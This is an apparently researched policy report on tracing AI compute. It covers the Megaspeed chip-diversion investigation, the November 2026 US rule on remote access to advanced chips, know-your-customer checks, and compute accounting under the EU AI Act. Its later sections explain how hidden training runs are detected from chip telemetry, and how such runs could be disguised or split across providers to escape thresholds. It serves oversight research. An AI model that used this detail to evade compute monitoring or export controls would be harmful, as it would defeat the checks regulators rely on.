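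Shareholder records don't reveal who financed these purchases. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was also one of Megaspeed's major customers. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, has alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars to Megaspeed through Apex. A loan secured on equipment is an ordinary way to pay for servers, and the lender may have no say in who uses them. But if one company is both the main lender and a major customer, it may matter more to the business than the registered owner.

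Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarises the New York Times as alleging that Megaspeed made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Only re-export without a licence would clearly have broken US rules. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. The excess could have been re-exported, but it could also have been in storage or in undisclosed buildings.

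US officials have said little about their evidence. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police are looking into suspected breaches of domestic law, and Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Johari, the Malaysian trade minister who had spoken of tenants re-exporting GPUs, said on 18 November that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had done so in violation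 of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. US officials confirm that BIS agents made an on-site check in June 2025, but the account of the findings comes from Megaspeed. The US investigation was still open a year later. In November 2026 the company said it had hired a US law firm to lead a census of its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls.

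Different records name different people as the head of Megaspeed. Alice Huang was managing director from March to November 2023, when Tan Yong Pong took over. Yet the US departments describe her as chief executive when agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left in August 2025. These accounts could all be accurate, because company registers list directors and may omit other executives. But a supplier that relied on the register in early 2025 would have thought she had left more than a year earlier.

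On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the six as Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products, a finding that requires no conviction. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

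Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that listing Megaspeed would have essentially no effect on its access to Nvidia's processors, because the listing lacks a designation that covers chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

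### The records that would settle the Megaspeed case

A list of serial numbers could largely settle whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. Server makers and distributors would list every chip they delivered to Speedmatrix and its sister companies. Inspectors would check the list against the chips in the racks, and Megaspeed would have to account for any that were missing. The company's promised census could count the chips on site, but that count would be of little use without the list of deliveries to compare it with.

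In November 2026, Bloomberg identified the maker of a rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre linked to Alice Huang, but not the buyer. A Shanghai company had offered the rack as collateral for a bank loan, and the filings included its serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built it. Gigabyte cited company policy in declining to say who had bought the rack or when, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Its sales records would show the first buyer, and that buyer's records might show the next. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips to the site. The company that pledged the rack describes its dealings with Megaspeed as "ordinary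 commercial cooperation".

Investigators would need Speedmatrix's rental contracts and usage logs to find out who used the chips remotely, because serial numbers would not show this. They would also need to identify each customer's ultimate parent and, if a customer was itself a reseller, obtain its contracts. The dates would matter too, because a rental that was legal in 2025 might affect a data centre's licences in 2027.

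### Testing resold access to a model

A model reseller's customers can't see which model produces their answers. If a law firm pays Ivy for Hazel's assistant but Ivy supplies another model, any record that says the firm used Hazel's model on Gorse's chips is wrong, however carefully the companies kept it.

The firm can test this by sending the same questions many times to Ivy and directly to Hazel. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers proves little. Suppose Hazel's own service answers yes to a yes-or-no question 70 times out of 100, and Ivy's answers yes 50 times out of 100. If the same model were behind both, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests. With the same percentages but only 20 answers from each service, it would arise about once in four tests.

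Longer answers need a measure of similarity, such as the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. The tester can then calculate

D = S(Hazel, Hazel) + S(Ivy, Ivy) − 2 × S(Hazel, Ivy)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, taken within one service's set or across the two. D should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To find out how close is close enough, the tester mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets and calculates D again, perhaps a thousand times. If the original D is larger than 95 per cent of these shuffled values, the two services probably behave differently.

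A difference would give the law firm grounds to ask Ivy for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove fraud. Ivy may add its own standing instructions, or Hazel may have updated the assistant between the two rounds of questions. A hosting company may also store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, which can change some answers. If the answers match, the firm can be more confident that it is getting Hazel's model, at least on the day of the test and for the kinds of question it asked. It still won't know whose chips the model runs on, and Hazel won't know that the firm exists.

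## Know-your-customer checks and the US rule of November 2026

Dogwood could find out about Hazel by requiring Elm to name its customers before leasing Elm any chips. Banks have long used similar checks, called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, to catch money laundering. The seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Applying these checks to compute means deciding which customers they cover, how many layers of resellers they extend through, and who can see the answers.

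### Early designs

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model. Providers would keep records on these customers and report the high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme kept up with frontier models and left smaller customers alone. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or cut it off at any time, while a chip seller can do neither after the sale. Other countries would have to take part, because customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting abroad.

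Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers: securing the models and data on their machines, keeping records that governments could use, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending service. Resale makes several of these roles harder to carry out. Dogwood can easily record that Elm leases 400 chips, but it can't verify what Hazel is training unless Elm passes on its questions. If Dogwood cuts off Elm to stop Hazel, it also shuts down Gorse.

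### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers of IaaS to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who rented very little. The required details included each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. Providers would also have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately owned at least 25 per cent of it or had substantial control over it. If five partners owned a company equally, none would have reached 25 per cent, but a partner who ran the business would still have counted.

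The proposal would also have required US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own checks, and to stop supplying those that didn't. If Dogwood were a US company and Elm a foreign one, Elm would have had to identify Hazel and the people behind Hazel's parent company.

Providers would have had to report to the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The executive order behind this part of the proposal set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Hazel's ten-day job takes at most 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of that, so such reports would have missed most fine-tuning.

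None of this took effect. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from January 2021 about foreign misuse of US cloud services and one from October 2023 about AI. In January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the training reports. He left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finish the customer identification part, but it does not appear to have done so.

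### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the supply of advanced chips depend on whom the chips will serve, rather than requiring cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers. BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, the text went on public display the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments, which are due by mid-January 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

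The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to what this section calls covered companies. A covered company is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Morrison Foerster note that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

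If a data centre begins to provide this much compute to covered companies after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Whoever sells chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres already serving covered companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period. BIS decides on applications case by case.

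A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

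The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review point out that a company installing chips in a US data centre does none of these. BIS's summary likewise refers to "overseas data centers", although the preamble to the rule refers at one point to data centres "wherever located". A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Texas therefore appears to fall outside the new control, whereas the same rental in Johor needs a licence. WilmerHale explain that the rule has no exception for data centres abroad that US companies run, so Oracle's reported lease to Tencent in Southeast Asia would presumably need a licence too. The proposal of January 2024 would have covered the rental in Texas, at least by requiring a record of who the customer was.

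### The threshold in chips

BIS gives the threshold only in TPP. National Law Review convert it into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 servers with eight chips each |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
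| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Their figure for the H100 is slightly higher than the 15,824 worked out earlier, with which it takes 759 chips.

This is a low limit for a frontier developer. The cluster of 8,000 Blackwell GPUs that Moonshot has discussed renting would total 288 million TPP if the chips were B200s, or 24 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have allowed a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The limit is high for a fine-tuner, though. Hazel's 64 chips total about one million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold.

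The threshold doesn't depend on how long anyone uses the chips. A covered company exceeds it by renting 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for three years, which allows several hundred times as much computation. Even at full speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 executive order. So BIS's rule applies to much smaller projects than the 2024 reports would have, if the customer is a covered company.

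How to count several covered companies at the same site is less certain. In the preamble, BIS refers to access by "an entity", whereas WilmerHale interprets the total as everything that covered companies receive there. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, each has only 1.6 million TPP, but their combined 15.8 million is over the threshold. A cautious operator would use the combined figure.

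Operators must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. According to National Law Review, a digital link is enough, even without a dedicated cable between the sites. Dogwood could not avoid the rule by splitting 1,000 chips between two buildings and letting a customer run one job on both.

An older provision, section 744.23, has a different test. As BIS now reads it, a licence has been required since 2023 when a covered company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total compute. This test can apply to sites far below the new threshold, such as a data centre with only 100 H100s where a Chinese company uses 60. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company using 800 exceeds the new threshold with just 8 per cent of the compute. Nvidia's reported instruction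 to keep at least 51 per cent of services for non-Chinese customers looks roughly like the older test. A large data centre could follow it and still reach the new threshold, because once a site has about 1,550 H100s, 49 per cent of the compute is enough to reach 12,000,000 TPP.

### Headquarters, parents and owners

The rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent because a check on the customer's address would miss most of the companies that BIS is concerned about. A Chinese company, for example, can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS already took the same approach to chip sales. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the licence requirement for covered companies extends to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance cleared up a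 doubt left by the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The checks have to cover more than the licence test does. A data centre must find out whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. Suppose a Shanghai investor owns 40 per cent of a company in Singapore, and its Singaporean founder owns the rest and runs it. The company's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China, so on the official wording it isn't a covered company. The data centre would still have to report the investor's stake. BIS's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies owned or controlled from the listed countries as covered companies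 themselves. The preamble doesn't support that reading, but a seller that followed it would refuse the Singaporean company.

The Affiliates Rule, another US rule on ownership, is suspended. Published by BIS in September 2025, it would extend the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. It applies when one or more listed companies together own at least 50 per cent of a foreign firm, and if the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply (MassPoint, 2025). For example, it would cover a cloud provider in which two listed companies hold 30 and 25 per cent. In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

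Until then, a listing doesn't automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries, which may be one reason Commerce named six related companies when it listed Megaspeed. Without the Affiliates Rule, Commerce would have to add by name any subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in December 2026. Under the rule, the restrictions would legally apply from the day the subsidiary was founded, but a seller would still need some way of learning that it belonged to Megaspeed.

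### Asking about the customer's customers

To show that it did not know its chips would serve covered companies, a seller must collect information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't answer, that is a red flag, the export-control term for a warning sign that a company must resolve before going ahead. A seller that ships without resolving it is presumed to have known that the chips would serve covered companies.

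Some of these checks existed before as advice. In May 2025 BIS published red flags for chip sales, which according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* included customers with little or no online presence, an unknown installation address and a parent company whose headquarters nobody could determine. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) made it a condition that the final recipient have strict KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends the checks to data centres around the world and adds a legal presumption that applies when questions go unanswered.

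The fictitious chain shows how the rule would work if Cedar's building were in Malaysia and Hazel's parent were in China. Birch wants to sell Dogwood another 125 servers and asks who its customers are. Dogwood truthfully answers that they are Fir and Elm, and that neither has Chinese owners. But the rule also counts indirect access through an intermediary, so Dogwood has to ask Elm who rents from it, and Elm has to ask Hazel about its parent. Hazel's 64 chips are well below the threshold, so Birch can go ahead, but it can't know that until the answers have come back up the chain.

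Elm may not want to answer, because Dogwood could use a list of Elm's customers to sell to them directly. Elm may also have promised its customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts for data-centre capacity may not give operators the right to this information. New contracts can include that right, but a lease signed in 2025 may run for years.

Birch has some power over Dogwood as long as Dogwood wants more servers. Dogwood has its own reason to ask, because it is liable if the use of its existing chips changes. Neither can easily tell whether an answer is true. If Elm signs a false statement and nothing else looks suspicious, Birch has a good argument that it didn't know. The presumption penalises a refusal to answer more reliably than a plausible lie. The rule's effect on tracing will depend on how often BIS checks the answers against billing records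 or ownership documents.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the rule also covers intermediaries that train, help train or supply models for restricted companies. Suppose Fir rents 800 of Dogwood's chips, or 12.7 million TPP, and trains a model on them for a company in Shanghai. Fir has no Chinese owners, so an ownership check would find nothing, and Dogwood would have to ask what Fir is training and for whom. Jones Day agree that such a case would require a licence.

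This part of the rule comes closest to tracing fine-tuning, but it is hard to apply in some cases. For example, a company that answers questions with a hosted model may serve thousands of customers from the same chips, a few of them Chinese. TPP measures the chips, so it's not obvious how much of it to attribute to a customer who sends a hundred requests a day. Counting the whole cluster would involve BIS in almost every large AI service, while counting only each customer's share would require records of how the chips' time was divided between customers.

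A data centre needs no licence to provide compute to covered companies if they use it only for recommendation systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, as on online shops and social media. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance, which reportedly leases a great deal of capacity in Malaysia, runs both kinds of system. The same GPUs can often run either, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer's software does and notice if that changes.

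### What the monthly reports contain

Section 743.10 requires monthly reports on shipments to the five named countries when the recipient is exempt because of its US headquarters or US parent. The supplier files each report by the first business day of the following month. Suppose Birch ships its 125 servers to Dogwood in Malaysia, and a US company owns Dogwood. National Law Review lists the report's fields, and the table below fills them in for this invented shipment.

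| Field | Entry for the invented shipment |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | Birch and Dogwood |
| Their ultimate parents | Birch's parent, and Dogwood's in the United States |
| Ultimate destination | Cedar's building, Malaysia |
| Any additional end users | None known, or perhaps Elm and Fir |
| Export-control classification | The exact paragraph for servers with advanced chips |
| Product name and stock number | Birch's server model |
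| TPP | 15,824 for each chip, or 126,592 for each server |
| Quantity | 125 servers |
| Transaction date | The date of the sale |

The report is a standard record in which every supplier fills in the same fields, so BIS can add up what different companies have shipped to Malaysia or to one parent company. Outsiders can't read the reports sent to BIS, but the list of fields is public, so Dogwood and Birch could copy it for their own contracts. BIS warns that its published instructions for claiming exclusions under the rule may change, so a company that built its software around the first version might have to revise it.

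Small ambiguities in the fields would make the totals wrong. If Birch entered a quantity of 125 and a TPP of 15,824, a reader might count 125 chips instead of 1,000. The meaning of "end user" matters even more. Dogwood owns the servers, Elm leases many of them, and Hazel's work runs on 64 of the chips. If suppliers interpret "end user" differently, the reports will show this same arrangement as either a cloud company using its own chips or a list of unrelated tenants.

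The list has no field for serial numbers, so an inspector could not match the chips in Cedar's building to Birch's shipment. It also has no field for rental periods, so it would not show Hazel's ten days.

The reports cover shipments to US-owned companies, which are the ones BIS worries about least. Other buyers in the five countries have to apply for a licence, and BIS can ask about their customers in the process. A shipment to Japan or Norway usually requires neither a report nor a licence under the November rule. The seller keeps its notes on the customer's KYC checks, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

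### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS previously held that renting out compute is not an export, a view it set out in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS now argues that the new control is a logical extension of existing ones. The chips remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. When a data centre starts to use them for a prohibited purpose, BIS counts the change as a transfer within a foreign country, although the chips stay in the same rack. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over such transfers and lets it restrict exports for end uses it considers a threat.

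WilmerHale doubt that the act goes this far. Their best evidence is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a cloud-access bill that the Senate had yet to pass, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law. They also note that the rule requires existing data centres to obtain licences without identifying which prohibition the licences would lift.

The objection is stronger against the operator's duties than against the seller's checks. Refusing to let Birch ship new chips to a data centre because of who will use them is ordinary export control. Requiring Dogwood to get a licence for chips it bought lawfully in 2024 and has not moved since is much closer to regulating a service. If a court accepted WilmerHale's argument, it might strike down the operator's duties and leave the seller's checks in place. Tracing would then stop at the sale, and nobody would have to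 record a later change of customers. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this uncertainty.

BIS's reading of the older section 744.23 is just as contentious. National Law Review treats it as a retroactive ban, because it means that some rentals by companies that relied on the earlier advice have been illegal since 2023. BIS tells companies that have violated the section to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. These disclosures could provide a good deal of information about past customers, but only from companies that choose to report themselves rather than wait to see whether BIS discovers the violations.

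The rule may also lack firm support within the government. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and drafted it. WilmerHale think this suggests disagreement between agencies. BIS would still have to review the licence applications.

### How sellers and data centres may respond

A seller can avoid much of the work by refusing any neocloud with Chinese customers, though the rule doesn't require this. Under the new threshold, a Chinese company may rent 700 H100s from Dogwood without anyone needing a licence. But Birch would have to make sure that the number is 700 and will not grow to 800, while a ban on Chinese customers is easy to write into a contract and somewhat easier to check. Birch also loses more from a violation than it gains from one neocloud's order, particularly when chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting.

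Such refusals could make tracing harder. A Chinese start-up renting 50 chips has no reason to hide its owner unless disclosure would mean losing the service. In that case, it may rent through a friend's company in Dubai, and the KYC file will then list the wrong final user. The threshold gives honest small customers some protection, which they lose if sellers treat it as zero.

Nvidia's plan to make neoclouds abroad use Fleet Intelligence is a more technical response, though the tool doesn't identify the neoclouds' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to work out which customers and contracts the rule affects and how much revenue is at risk. The firm also mentions the president's recent comments about possible limits on US companies that operate data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

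### What the rule leaves untraced

The rule requires asking whether covered companies receive more than a certain amount of compute. That question leaves out much of the compute that a regulator or researcher might want to trace. The cases below are invented, and all the chips in them are as fast as an H100.

| Rental | Total TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 800 chips in one Malaysian data centre | 12.7 million | Yes |
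| A Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres abroad | 110.8 million | Probably not |
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Texas | 79.1 million | No |
| A Canadian company rents 5,000 chips in Norway for its own use | 79.1 million | No |
| A Singaporean company rents 800 chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company | 12.7 million | Yes, if the seller or operator knows |

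Splitting a rental among ten providers is inconvenient for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for running models or for many small fine-tuning jobs, which can run separately. Each provider would see only its own 700 chips and correctly conclude that the rental was below the threshold. If the customer connected the sites itself and ran one job across them, they might count as linked data centres, but the providers might not know about each other. To find the total, BIS would have to combine customer records that the rule leaves with the ten companies.

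The example of the Canadian company shows how little the rule does for AI safety, since the rule contains no general duty to report a very large training run. Dogwood may record only that a customer has no Chinese owners. An inspector who later read the file would learn that the customer had passed the check, but might learn nothing about its model.

The rule also gives the public no new way to see who uses compute. A law firm that wanted to know whose machines handled its documents would have no right to see the KYC files, and a researcher could not routinely obtain the monthly reports. Both might learn of a violation if BIS announced a penalty, but that could happen years after the rental.

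Even a complete and truthful file on Hazel would contain more about the customer than about its computing work. It could include Hazel's name, its parent in China and the 64 chips it was entitled to use, but it would not have to show whether Hazel used them for all ten days or only one.

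## Measuring how much compute was used

Elm's invoice to Hazel lists 15,360 chip-hours, regardless of how busy the chips were. Calculating how much computing Hazel did requires combining the invoice with figures that only Hazel has, and there is no agreed way to do this. According to an undated CSET article, companies keep their finances under common accounting standards, but no generally accepted standard exists for compute.

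### Counting from the chips or from the model

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's AI Act applies to large models, describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. U is well below 100 per cent in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples.

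Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent of peak. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the total is

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, making about six per parameter for each token. Training a model with 340 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run above could have produced such a model.

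The formula suits large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so counting them all would overstate the compute.

Providers mainly contribute records of chip-hours. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect these for billing and that customers can hardly falsify them. A chip's peak speed is public but depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so a provider that wrongly assumed 16 bits could miss up to half of the total. Some providers also log how busy each chip is, but a chip can be busy all day without coming close to its peak speed. Only the developer has the exact share of peak speed achieved, the number of parameters and training tokens,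 and a list of which jobs went into which model. If the developer rents compute through a reseller, the reseller has the record of each customer's chip-hours.

The two methods are most useful together. At full speed, the 10,000 chips could have done 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the developer reports 3.1 × 10²⁵, that implies the chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed, which is unremarkable. If it reports 8 × 10²⁴, the implied average is about 10 per cent, and an auditor would want to know whether the chips were idle, did other work, or did training that the developer left out. A smaller mismatch may have a harmless explanation. Some developers save memory by repeating part of the calculation instead of storing its results, which can raise the six operations to about eight, and only the hardware count includes these repeats.

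### One training run at four providers

If the developer spreads the same run evenly over four providers, each supplies 2,500 chips, which do about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole run used about three times that amount, but each provider's record is below the threshold.

An honest developer would add up the four amounts and report the total. Officials could use the providers' records to check on a developer that didn't, but to combine the records they would have to know that the four customers were the same company or had the same parent, and that all the chips were used for one model. CSET suggests that providers issue usage reports in a standard format so that customers can add up their usage across providers. Officials with access to those reports could add them up too.

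Newer training methods make it easier to split a run across sites, because the sites need to exchange data less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice how much data a customer's chips exchange with outside addresses, but would struggle to interpret the traffic without information from the other providers. According to the paper, it is uncertain how likely anyone is to split a run this way.

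Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. At the rate in the example, each provider's 2,500 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 117 days, so a provider that recorded the rate could notice a customer even if it left after 90. They also argue that a threshold just above the largest existing models is hard to evade by splitting a run among providers. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. The EU's threshold has become much easier to evade this way, since the run in the example needs only four providers.

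For a smaller cluster, a small change in the share of peak performance can move the total across the EU threshold. About 760 H100s are just enough to exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the US rule of November 2026. Running for a year at 40 per cent of peak, they do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly under the EU threshold, but at 43 per cent they would exceed it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, which here means from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that knew only the chip-hours couldn't tell which side of the threshold this customer was on, or whether it was training a model at all.

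### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to look different from other work, even to a provider that never read the customer's data. It would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world. Earlier studies had trained software to sort AI jobs by type from technical readings, with up to 95 per cent accuracy. But those studies mostly used jobs the researchers had run themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

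Later tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether a chip was training an AI model. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, using nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and worked almost as well on chip models it had not seen before. It wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the non-training samples.

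The classifier would still produce many false alarms where training is rare. Suppose a provider takes one sample from each of 10,000 rentals, 100 of which are used for training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those 100, along with about 300 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could reduce the share of false alarms by ignoring small rentals and taking many samples from each large one.

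The result also depends on readings that no one has falsified. A cloud provider takes them from its own machines, where the customer can't easily alter them. A company that trains on its own chips controls the software that reports the readings, so it could fake them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring such a company would require hardware protections, including signed readings.

An inspector could instead attach a current probe to the chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier used these to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because of the moment when the chip updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp set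 up every training job so that at least one update fell within the five seconds, but a real job might update less often. The method also requires someone to enter the data centre and attach the probe.

Both teams tried to disguise training as something else. When Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full knowledge of an earlier classifier, an improved version of that classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises that were new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of their four disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. Disguises slow training down, so the time lost grows with the size of the run. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight, so neither result shows what would happen in a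 cluster of 10,000 chips.

Other signals are less developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers number formats an unreliable way to tell training a model from running one, because developers have trained large models with the low-precision numbers once associated with running them. It rates watching for changes to the weights in memory as moderately feasible within three years. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring how long predetermined calculations and memory accesses take, for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

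Rahman and Tajdari count fine-tuning as training, and so do Gargiulo and Kulp. A positive result on Hazel's 64 chips would therefore show that Hazel had trained a model there, but not whether it had fine-tuned Fir's model or trained a new one from scratch.

### What the rules count

Even a complete log of chip-hours, correctly sorted into training and other work, would not show which hours to count toward a model. The EU gives the most detailed guidance on this. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it may count as presenting systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

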